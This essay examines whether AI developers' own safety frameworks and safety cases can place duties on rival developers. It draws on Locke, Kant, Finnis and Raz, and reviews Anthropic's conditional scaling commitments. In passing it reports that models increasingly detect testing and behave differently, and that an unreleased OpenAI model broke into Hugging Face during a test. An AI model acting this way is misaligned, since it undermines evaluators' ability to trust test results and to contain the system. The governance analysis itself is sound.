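# Whether AI developers' own safety cases can bind their rivals or need external authority

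## What developers decide for themselves, and what it means to bind someone else

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each publishes its own policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous, tests its own models for those abilities, and decides what to release and with which protections. A few jurisdictions have started to write parts of this practice into law, but most of it was still voluntary at the start of 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It is therefore unclear whether one company's safety judgement can place any obligation on another.

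Suppose developer A concludes that a model able to break into well-defended computer networks needs a filter that blocks hacking requests, and that its weights (the numbers that make up the model, which let anyone who has them run and alter it) must not be published. Developer B has read A's reasoning but is about to release a model of similar ability with neither safeguard. What, if anything, must B do because of A's conclusion?

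Something close to this happened in 2026. *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos in April and said it could not share it with the public because hackers might use it. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a version with guardrails against hacking. Then in November the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Kimi roughly matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three simulated networks built for attack tests, though neither model completed the hardest one. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also points out that users can strip the safeguards from a model with open weights, and that nobody can recall it. Three test networks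 are a narrow basis for calling two models equivalent. Still, Anthropic had treated restricted access as necessary for a model with this kind of ability, and a comparable ability is now available in a model whose safeguards users can remove.

Anthropic is Moonshot's competitor and has no authority over it, so it is not obvious that Moonshot should have deferred. But the gap between their safeguards matters to both companies, because a safeguard does much less good when attackers can switch to a rival's model. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its own policy that its measures work for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection" (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026).

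### Frameworks, thresholds and safety cases

A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a developer's published policy on thresholds, testing and safeguards. The core of most frameworks is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting promises "if-then commitments". If tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, for instance, the developer will tighten security and monitor use. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two such levels. At "High" the company must have safeguards in place, and at "Critical" it must halt further development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard.

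Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to June 2026, graded nine leading developers. Five had frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), and the index urged the other four (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) to publish full ones. Moonshot is not among the twelve companies or the nine graded developers.

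An outsider learns little from the fact that a developer has a framework. Anterola and colleagues note that the evaluation group METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting deployment in nine. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The criteria are demanding for such young documents, but the median score of 18% suggests that most frameworks commit developers to rather little.

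While a framework covers all of a company's frontier models, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The method comes from older safety-critical industries, beginning with British nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The developer starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe and has to argue otherwise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds a requirement that matters a great deal for rivals. A developer must show that it followed its framework and also why following it keeps risk acceptable, which means defending the thresholds themselves. Few if any AI developers do this to the standard of the older industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north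 star".

### A safety case in miniature

Safety engineers often divide a case into claims, arguments and evidence. The argument, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines it, is the rule that connects what the developer knows or assumes to what it wants to establish. A small example with invented figures shows how the parts fit. It borrows a formula from Anterola and colleagues, who estimate the expected harm from one type of attack as

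expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

Developer A wants to offer a new model through its own online service, with a filter on hacking requests.

*Claim.* If the model is offered in this way for the next twelve months, it will add less than $100 million a year to the expected damage from ransomware, in which attackers lock a firm's files and demand payment.

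Attackers who use the model can do more damage by trying more often, succeeding more often or hurting each victim more. If the combined increase is small, so is the added damage.

*Evidence.* Incident records show 10,000 attempts a year without the model, of which 2% succeed at a cost of $1 million each, or $200 million in total. A estimates from tests on a simulated company network that the model would raise the success rate to 2.2%. A also expects attempts to rise to 12,000, based on its records of misuse. Damage per victim stays the same, so the new total is $264 million. The model therefore adds $64 million, and A's claim holds.

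A second team, just as competent, could look at the same model and reach the opposite verdict by changing any one of several inputs.

| What the second team changes | Added damage per year | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $64 million | $100 million | Safe enough |
| Threat: also counts theft of trade secrets, worth $50 million | $114 million | $100 million | Not safe enough |
| Testing: gives testers better tools and finds a 2.6% success rate | $112 million | $100 million | Not safe enough |
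| Tolerable risk: sets a lower limit | $64 million | $50 million | Not safe enough |
| Setting: assumes open weights, which double the added damage | $128 million | $100 million | Not safe enough |

Real developers differ on all of these. On the threat, for example, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on an outcome, extra expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's "High" level depends on what the model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anterola and colleagues observe that the same model can therefore meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. They found no cyber threshold in the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. If later versions did not add one, Anthropic chose to hold Mythos back without its written policy requiring it.

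Outsiders can't easily compare how strong developers' tests are. Red teams test a model by playing the attacker, and their results vary with who is on the team, what tools they have and how many rounds they get. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently (Bengio and colleagues list both problems). Published reports often leave out what a rival would need to check the work. When researchers drew up standard reporting criteria for chemical and biological tests, no developer's model report met them all, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

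Disagreement about tolerable risk is different because no experiment can settle it. In a sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Most real frameworks contain no such number. Some developers measure only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, including rivals' models. On that measure, if B releases a comparable model first, A's $64 million could shrink towards zero without any change to A's model. Bengio and colleagues warn that many small increases can add up to a large total.

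Safety cases are not arbitrary. If A puts the true success rate at 2.2% and B puts it at 2.6%, at least one of them is wrong, and better tests could show which. But B can accept all of A's measurements and still reject A's verdict because B tolerates more risk. A's evidence may give B a reason to re-examine its own model, but A's verdict also depends on the limit A chose, and B needs some further reason to adopt that limit.

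Putting numbers on the inputs does not remove the difficulty. Anterola and colleagues describe the values in their cyber model as illustrative and judge the evidence on biological risk too thin to support any numerical threshold.

### Three jobs in one company

Someone has to write the safety standard, someone has to judge whether a particular model meets it, and someone has to act on that judgment. At present, the company that develops a model often does all three.

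In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and paused work on it. The company also announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, the document that contains the threshold, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In that breach, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI-hosting platform Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

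All of this can happen in good faith. OpenAI accepted a costly delay and explained the rewrite by saying that the text, mostly from December 2023, no longer suited its systems. The new version could well be stricter, but a rival cannot know that in advance and has no say in it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them since February 2026.

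Revisions can change what a standard requires. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares earlier and later wordings. One developer's threshold originally covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially. The later text covers only a model that "has been used" in that way, so the threshold doesn't apply until the speed-up has happened. Another developer once ruled out external release of any model in its "high" risk tier and now permits release if safeguards reduce the risk.

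Developers' rules about who can act on a verdict are often just as loose. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group, and reports that it is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment against the executives' wishes. It found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

Outsiders do little to fill these gaps. Bengio and colleagues found no established pre-release check on a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists separate regulatory gaps in the definition of acceptable risk, the independent verification of safety claims and the power to stop a system. Even Microsoft, which has its own framework, now proposes in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) that companies keep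 testing internally, that qualified third parties assess the results, and that governments set the standards and test the most advanced models before release.

### What "binding" can mean

People use the word "binding" for at least four different relations between A's conclusion and B's conduct.

- **Influence.** B reads A's safety case, or notices that customers prefer A's caution, and adds the filter. B had no duty to do so.
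- **Moral duty.** B ought to add the filter and acts wrongly if it refuses, but no official can make it comply.
- **Legal duty.** A statute, a contract or a court ruling requires B to add the filter. The duty may still have no practical force, for example if the statute carries no penalty or B operates beyond the court's reach.
- **Enforceable legal duty.** Some body can find B in breach and then fine it, order it to pay damages or stop the release.

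To bind someone, in the strict sense, is to create a duty that they have whether or not they agree with its content. Influence, however effective, does not bind a rival, because the rival remains free to refuse.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and that four more joined later. These commitments arguably created a moral duty, but they were voluntary and created no legal one. By contrast, Anthropic's own safety judgement gave it no right to ignore a government order. Anthropic had judged Claude Fable 5 safe enough to release. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the model's suspension under an export-control directive, the Future of Life Institute reports.

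Binding oneself is also much easier than binding someone else. A developer can promise to follow its own framework, and customers or the public may fairly complain if it does not. But the promise is weak while the developer can amend it alone. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. To bind a rival, a developer needs more than a better policy. The rival might consent, or a moral reason might apply to it regardless of the developer's opinion. An authority the rival already answers to, such as a court or legislature, might also adopt the developer's standard or set its own.

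Four questions help to test any proposed way of turning A's conclusion into a duty on B: whom it binds, what it requires, who decides, and what the penalty is for breaking it. In the Mythos case, Anthropic's decision bound at most Anthropic and placed no duty on Moonshot. It committed Anthropic to hold back one model until it had guardrails it considered adequate. Anthropic could have reversed the decision, and the only evident penalty would have been damage to its reputation.

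## Why one company's judgement might or might not create a duty for another

A developer's safety judgement has no legal force over its rivals, but it could have moral force. If developer A has good reasons to think that a certain kind of model needs a filter, developer B might be wrong to ignore those reasons. Philosophers have asked for centuries how one person's decision can oblige another person of equal standing. Most of them had individuals and governments in mind, but frontier developers are in a similar situation. They are equals who can endanger one another and outsiders, and no common authority has settled most of the rules.

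### Judging in one's own cause

In his *Second Treatise*, the English philosopher John Locke imagined people living without a common government, which he called the state of nature. He argued that they would still have duties, because they could know by reason that "no one ought to harm another in his Life, Health, Liberty, or Possessions". Since nobody there outranks anybody else, he held that anyone may punish a person who breaks this rule.

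In Locke's state of nature, everyone judges their own disputes. Self-love makes people lenient towards themselves and their friends, and anger makes them too harsh towards others. Locke concluded that the state of nature lacks three things that government is supposed to supply: a settled and known law, an impartial judge with authority to decide disputes, and the power to carry out the judge's decisions.

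Developer A has a financial interest in finding its own model safe. If A also ruled on developer B's model, it would have a financial interest in finding that model unsafe, since a delay for B could bring A customers. A might be entirely sincere and still be biased in both cases. If B expects A's warnings to serve A's sales, B may also dismiss a warning that is correct. This is similar to a point in a commentary on Locke from Essential Scholars (2022), that people who expect unjust treatment may rush to faulty judgements themselves.

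Locke's argument gives B a reason to discount A's conclusions, but it doesn't show that A is wrong, and it doesn't apply if A has no stake in the outcome. The argument also covers governments. Locke pointed out that an absolute monarch is also a man judging his own case, except that everyone has to submit to him. Replacing a company with an official therefore doesn't solve the problem if the official is just as partial.

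### Why good faith is not enough

Immanuel Kant's argument in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797) doesn't depend on bias. As Ripstein (2009) reconstructs it in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, the problem would remain "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be".

1. Every person has an equal right to be independent of other people's choices.
2. If A could give B a new duty simply by deciding to, B's freedom would depend on A's choice.
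3. A's decision alone therefore cannot give B a new duty.
4. People nevertheless need some rules that bind everyone, for example about who owns what.
5. Only a decision made in everyone's name, through public institutions, can supply such rules.

Kant's main example is property. When somebody fences off unowned land, everyone else acquires a duty to keep out, even though they had no say. Kant thought this duty could bind them only if the person who built the fence was using a power conferred by the public. Even if the arrangement benefits everyone, that alone doesn't entitle anyone to force others into it. A private association also has only the powers its members transfer to it, so five developers who agree on a standard have no more authority over a sixth than one developer has.

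The philosopher A. John Simmons objects that people impose duties on one another all the time. Someone who starts a game on a public tennis court obliges others not to interfere. Someone who writes a will or registers a patent restricts what everyone else may do, and a collector who buys a rare stamp stops others who were saving up for it from buying it. Ripstein replies that wills, patents and public tennis courts all rely on public institutions. Buying the stamp creates no new duty, since the other collectors already had a duty not to take a stamp that belonged to someone else. They are only disappointed, as B would be if customers came to prefer A's safeguards.

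Kant also saw a difficulty in applying rules that everyone accepts. Two neighbours can agree that each owns their own land and disagree in good faith about where the boundary runs. A more detailed rule may help, but somebody has to apply that too. Ripstein extends the point to safety. People owe one another the reasonable care of an ordinary person. Doing one's best is not enough, because then everyone's safety would depend on the abilities and opinions of whoever endangers them. Neither party to a dispute can decide for both what reasonable care requires, but a court can. Its final ruling binds them because it has public authority to decide, even though judges make mistakes.

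This counts against both developers. B cannot defend a reckless release by saying that it followed its own policy, and A cannot make its own policy the standard for B's conduct. Kant also argued that people who cannot avoid affecting one another must enter a common legal order, and that others may force them to if they refuse. If that holds for companies, B does not have to obey A but may still have a duty to accept public rules that bind them both.

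### A limit of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000

Suppose companies A and B agree that a developer must keep the yearly chance that its models cause a mass-casualty disaster very low. A sets its limit at 1 in 10,000 and B at 1 in 1,000. They also agree that B's new model would carry a yearly risk of 1 in 3,000, so it passes B's test but fails A's.

The medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas used the word *determinatio* for the step from a general principle to a specific rule. John Finnis, a legal philosopher who follows Aquinas on this point, illustrates it with a door. A door for people has to be more than half a metre high and need not be higher than 2.5 metres. The builder can reasonably choose any height within that range, but somebody has to choose one before there can be a door. Similarly, the need to protect life explains why a road should have a speed limit, but not why the limit should be 70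 miles an hour rather than 65.

A risk limit is partly like this. A yearly risk of 1 in 10 would violate any plausible duty of care, and a demand for zero risk would rule out cars as well as AI models. Between those extremes, careful people can disagree about how much danger the benefits of AI justify. But the comparison with doors is imperfect, because a disaster is ten times as likely at a risk of 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 10,000, and most of the people who might die in one work for neither company.

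They need a common answer because the danger to the public depends on all developers together. Take ten developers, each exactly at its limit for 20 years, and assume that their risks are independent. If *p* is the yearly limit, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰.

This comes to about 18% with a limit of 1 in 1,000 and about 2% with a limit of 1 in 10,000. If A alone adopts the stricter limit, the figure falls only to about 17%, so the stricter limit achieves little unless the others adopt it too.

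Finnis argues that a group can settle a choice of this kind only by unanimity or by authority. Promises count as a form of unanimity, since each party has to agree. If developers cannot agree, someone must choose for them, but A doesn't gain that authority merely by having proposed a number first. For Finnis, authority presumptively belongs to whoever can in fact get nearly everyone to comply, except that where a constitution says who makes the rules, people should normally follow the constitution. A meets neither test, because B ignores it and no constitution gives it the power to make rules.

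*The Authority of Law in the Predicament of Contemporary Social Theory* (Finnis, 1985) gives the example of a farmer who thinks a policy against polluting rivers is a mistake. A campaign for clean rivers gives the farmer no sufficient reason to join in. Once the policy becomes law, however, fairness gives the farmer a reason to comply, because the legal system protects the farm and enforces the farmer's contracts by placing burdens on other people, and the farmer should accept some burdens in return. A's published safety case is like the campaign. B may reasonably remain unconvinced by it and still have a duty to obey a statute with the same content, since B also relies on the courts to protect its contracts and property.

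Finnis was answering the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought it was people's actual cooperation in keeping the rivers clean that mattered morally, whether it came from law, campaigning or habit. George Duke, a philosopher at Deakin University, thinks Finnis's account is vulnerable to Raz's objection that coordination often doesn't need a government. The argument from fairness is also weaker for a foreign developer that benefits little from the legal system in question.

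### Experts and authorities

Raz's own theory is more promising for A because it allows authority to rest on superior judgement. He distinguished theoretical authority from practical authority. A chemist who identifies a gas as poisonous has theoretical authority and gives people a reason to believe something. A fire officer who orders people out of a building has practical authority. The order gives them a reason to leave and replaces their own weighing of the arguments for staying and going.

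A safety case can give company A theoretical authority. If A has the best tests of hacking ability, company B may have good reason to accept A's estimate instead of its own. B would then have a new belief about its model, but no instruction about whether to release it.

To gain practical authority, A would have to pass Raz's normal justification test. A has authority over B if following A's directives would help B comply with the reasons that already apply to B better than following B's own judgement would. Raz called this account the service conception and returned to it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). He added that directives should rest on reasons that apply to their recipients. An order from A would therefore have to reflect B's duties to the public and legitimate interests, not A's wish to stay ahead.

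A leading developer might do well on part of this test. It often encounters dangerous abilities first, and it may have more and better testers than a rival with no safety framework. But A knows much less about B's system than about its own. B controls the training records, the unreleased versions and the details of the safeguards, and an article in Lawfare observes that developers have no clear business interest in disclosing some information about their training practices. A also has the commercial interest that worried Locke. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) raises a related concern about giving model providers the last word over what their business customers do with AI, and calls this "authority without consequence". A would be in that position towards B, since B would bear the consequences of any delay that A ordered.

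As a hypothetical example of how these factors can combine, suppose B faces 100 release decisions and would get 80 of them right. A would get 90 right if it had full access and no stake. If missing information leads A to get eight of those 90 wrong and self-interest leads it to get another five wrong, A gets 77 right, and B does better to trust its own judgement.

However, counting the errors this way may favour B too much. A's self-interest would push it towards telling B to wait, and needlessly delaying a safe model usually does far less harm than releasing a catastrophic one. If most of B's 20 errors are dangerous releases and most of A's 23 are needless delays, B might well meet its duties better by obeying A. A could also pass the test on a narrow question, for example if it discovered a way to strip the safeguards from both companies' models and told B to fix the vulnerability that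 day.

Even then, A would not clearly have a right to B's obedience. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz's test supplies the wrong kind of reason for authority. A neighbour who is a doctor might plan my meals much better than I do, and I might be wise to follow her advice, but that would not give her standing to order me to follow it. On Darwall's view, B could likewise be foolish to ignore A's better judgement without being answerable to A. Raz himself did not think that passing the test was always sufficient for authority.

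### Duties that exist before any regulator

The best reply on A's behalf is to give up the claim to authority. B already has a duty not to impose grave risks on other people, and A's safety case may show what that duty requires. Similarly, a lorry driver already has a duty not to reverse into a child, and a passer-by who warns that a child is behind the lorry removes the driver's excuse for not knowing.

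Locke would agree, since his duty not to harm others exists before any government does. Kant's argument also leaves room for this reply. Ripstein distinguishes acts that create new duties from acts that only change how existing duties apply. If I move to a new spot, you must avoid bumping into me there, but your duty not to bump into people hasn't changed. New evidence can also change how an existing duty applies. Suppose A shows that a common training method produces models that help users make a biological weapon, and B used that method to train its model. B must then investigate. If the risk turns out to be 1 in 50 a year, B must not release the model, because no reasonable limit would permit that risk. B's duty holds whether or not B accepts A's conclusion, so it binds B in the strict sense.

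The reply is weaker for the model with a risk of 1 in 3,000. The evidence shows that B exceeds A's limit, but B's prior duty doesn't specify that limit or A's remedy. B might reduce the same risk by removing dangerous material from its training data instead of using A's filter. And if B says that A's tests were flawed, the duty provides no way to decide whose tests to believe. A sound safety case can therefore oblige B to take the evidence seriously and avoid clearly intolerable risks, but it can't by itself oblige B to adopt A's thresholds or accept A as the judge of whether B has met them.

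### Coordination without an authority

Developers may not need an authority to arrive at a common standard. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Convention* (1969) that people can solve coordination problems through regular patterns of behaviour that no one imposes. Each person follows the pattern because they expect others to follow it and prefer to do so if the others do. Finnis, although he emphasises authority, accepts that binding rules can develop in a similar way. For example, states developed customary rules about matters such as the passage of warships through coastal waters. They came to think that a common rule was desirable and that a particular pattern would be suitable, and enough of them then followed or tolerated it.

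Conventions could do a lot for AI safety where all developers gain from following them, such as reporting test results in the same format or using the same definition of a cyberattack. Nobody needs to force developers to follow these. A risk limit is harder to maintain by convention, because a developer that alone loosens its limit may release sooner and win customers, whereas a driver who alone switches to the other side of the road will soon crash. Lewis's argument shows that common standards don't always require an authority, but it doesn't show that a standard will hold when each party profits from breaking it, or that the pattern developers settle into will be safe enough for everyone else.

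### Doubts about the state

So far the argument has favoured public authority over A's, but some philosophers doubt that states have the authority they claim. Robert Paul Wolff argued in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) that people have a duty to decide for themselves what is right. Authority is a right to be obeyed, so anyone who accepts it gives up that responsibility. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* cites Simmons's distinction between a priori anarchism, which holds that a legitimate state is impossible, and a posteriori anarchism, which holds that existing states happen to fall short. Simmons thinks a state could be legitimate if its citizens had really consented to it, but that few citizens have.

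If either is right, a regulator's order to keep risk below 1 in 10,000 creates no moral duty merely because a regulator issued it. The order might still be enforceable, and B might have other moral reasons to comply, such as protecting the public. A's rule creates no such duty either, because B hasn't consented to it, and if a parliament cannot take over B's responsibility to decide for itself, neither can a competitor. Sceptics about the state can accept that people have a duty not to endanger others, but they leave open how to choose a limit when sincere people disagree and the choice cannot wait for everyone's consent.

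### How current writers judge the laboratories

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, has tried to measure how far existing arrangements for governing AI meet the conditions of legitimate authority. Rost takes six conditions from political theory:

- **Legitimacy:** those who are subject to decisions get reasons that they could reasonably accept.
- **Accountability:** an independent body can see what the decision-maker does, demand a justification and impose consequences.
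- **Corrigibility:** someone outside can correct or stop the AI system.
- **Non-domination:** affected people can effectively challenge decisions.
- **Subsidiarity:** decisions happen at the lowest level that can handle them well.
- **Resilience:** the arrangement doesn't collapse when one part fails.

Rost rated six arrangements on each condition. Four are most relevant here: developers' voluntary commitments, including their safety frameworks; the UK's AI Security Institute; the EU's AI Act; and regulation of AI medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

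| Condition | Voluntary commitments | UK institute | EU AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Failing | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability | Failing | Adequate | Strained | Strong |
| Corrigibility | Strained | Failing | Adequate | Strong |
| Non-domination | Failing | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |

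Voluntary commitments did worst, although Rost acknowledges that developers have invested more in safety than any law required. Developers set and apply their own standards, so no outside body could object or demand a justification when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025.

The ratings are one person's judgements, made with that person's own framework. Rost also says that the six cases aren't enough to tell whether voluntary commitments score badly because they are voluntary or because the models are so capable. The study examines whether developers answer to the people their systems affect, and doesn't directly measure authority over rivals. But a company that doesn't meet the conditions of legitimate authority over its own decisions has a weak claim to it over a competitor's.

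*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) replies to an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators within each developer, setting common rules for developers in democratic countries, and coordinating with China. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere and that the proposals might be good, but objects that all of them would benefit Anthropic, which is ahead in the race it wants to slow, and that Anthropic could revise them whenever they got in its way.

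Karpf is especially sceptical about the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but governments require those supervisors and back the requirement with the threat of heavy fines. Karpf predicts that an evaluator who sits among Anthropic's staff, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf instead compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

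A proposal that serves Anthropic's commercial interest deserves scrutiny, but that interest is a poor reason to reject it, because the same rule can also protect the public. Karpf's claim that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself also seems too strong, since by Karpf's own account Amodei wants governments to require testing and auditing across the industry. The more persuasive part of the objection is that evaluators whom a company invites in and can dismiss have no authority over that company, let alone its rivals.

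An article in City Journal calls self-regulation an old and often successful way to manage new technologies and the best prospect for sensible AI measures. But it concedes that self-regulation depends on collaboration, and that the AI industry is "wired for competition".

### What a public process needs

Rost's ratings suggest that being part of government is not enough to give a body authority over developers. The UK institute is part of the state, yet it got a failing mark for corrigibility because it could not compel developers to change a model or block its release. Getting the right answer is not enough either. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that a democracy's authority depends on how it reaches its decisions as well as on how sound they are.

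Before setting a risk limit, the public body should hear from everyone the limit would affect. That includes B, which might otherwise face a rule that A drafted to suit its own technology. It also includes the people who would suffer in a disaster, who have more to lose from a lax limit than either company. If the public body then chooses 1 in 10,000, it should explain why 1 in 1,000 would be too dangerous, with reasons that make sense to someone who doesn't share A's commercial aims.

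B also needs a way to appeal. It might accept the limit but dispute a finding that its model carries a risk of 1 in 3,000, and Kant's separation of lawmaking from judging suggests that the body that wrote the rule should not make the final decision. Someone must make a final decision, however, to end the dispute. Finally, the limit should be open to revision, because estimates of AI risk are poor and models change quickly. No developer could change it alone, as A can change its own policy. A process with all these features could still pick the wrong number, but B would have much less reason to complain that it was bound by a competitor's rule.

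A public process of this kind binds only those subject to the legal system behind it. Locke noted that independent governments are in a state of nature towards one another, so a limit set in one country does not automatically bind a developer in another. But he thought a promise could bind people who share no government. A bargain between a Swiss and a Native American in the woods of America binds them both, he wrote, because the duty to keep one's word belongs to people as people and not as members of a society. B could therefore take on a moral duty to meet A's standard by promising to do so.

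## Promises that depend on what rivals do

A developer can't give its rivals orders, but it can make promises about its own conduct. If it promises to pause whenever its safeguards are inadequate, whatever anyone else does, a less careful company may overtake it. A conditional commitment limits that risk because the developer promises to take a safety measure only if rivals do the same, or only in stated competitive conditions.

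A promise that depends on what a rival does places no duty on that rival. It even gives the rival some control over the developer that made the promise, since the rival can release the developer from it by being careless. The promise is useful mainly as reassurance. A rival that wants to be careful but fears being overtaken may slow down if it knows that others will too.

### From a pledge to pause to a conditional plan

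Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises it as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards made the risk acceptable. Each level of capability had a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to pause.

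The pledge always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic made the exception much wider. It could now lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. If it did, it would also press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the pledge was firmer than it was. Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

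Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) dropped the pledge. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic aspires to promote the industry-wide recommendations but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's own plans are close to its recommendations for the whole industry. It will keep its existing ASL-3 protections, which include automatic filters on dangerous requests, and expects them to meet the industry-wide standard. For models that could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends more than it promises. It thinks every developer of such models should be able to keep even well-resourced attackers from stealing its model weights,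 which would probably require what the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4. Anthropic does not promise that level of security, but it does promise ambitious security research, better monitoring of its staff and systems, and published reports.

In a post announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) explained why the old approach had become hard to sustain. Thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter. This left Anthropic with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act, and governments were more interested in competitiveness anyway. In addition, no single company could put some of the future safeguards in place. RAND describes its highest security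 level as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

The policy's main argument is about collective action: if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence events. An executive told TIME, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic gave up the pledge in anticipation of this situation, which it concedes has not yet arisen.

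The old pledge already had an exception for careless rivals, but Williams and Freund point out that the starting point has changed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors were lax. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them only if competitors are careful or far behind. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing. In that case, the old policy required it to keep its safeguards, while the new one doesn't require it to add any.

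### What Anthropic promises now

The conditional promises are in Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The appendix describes three scenarios.

| Scenario | Trigger | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises | Delay promised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and no competitor will have one soon | Clear evidence about every competitor | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
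| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Strong evidence about each of them | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell | Yes, until it has done so |
| General upleveling | One competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence about that safeguard | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

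Anthropic decides whether any of these scenarios has occurred. Its Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, makes the final decisions on development and deployment. Outside reviewers may comment on the company's risk reports, but the policy gives nobody outside Anthropic the power to declare that a scenario applies. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its best judgement. The board can also change the promises after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors. The policy sets no penalty for breaking a promise, though doing so would embarrass the company.

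Anthropic's promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated to about double its earlier rate, probably because AI is automating the research.

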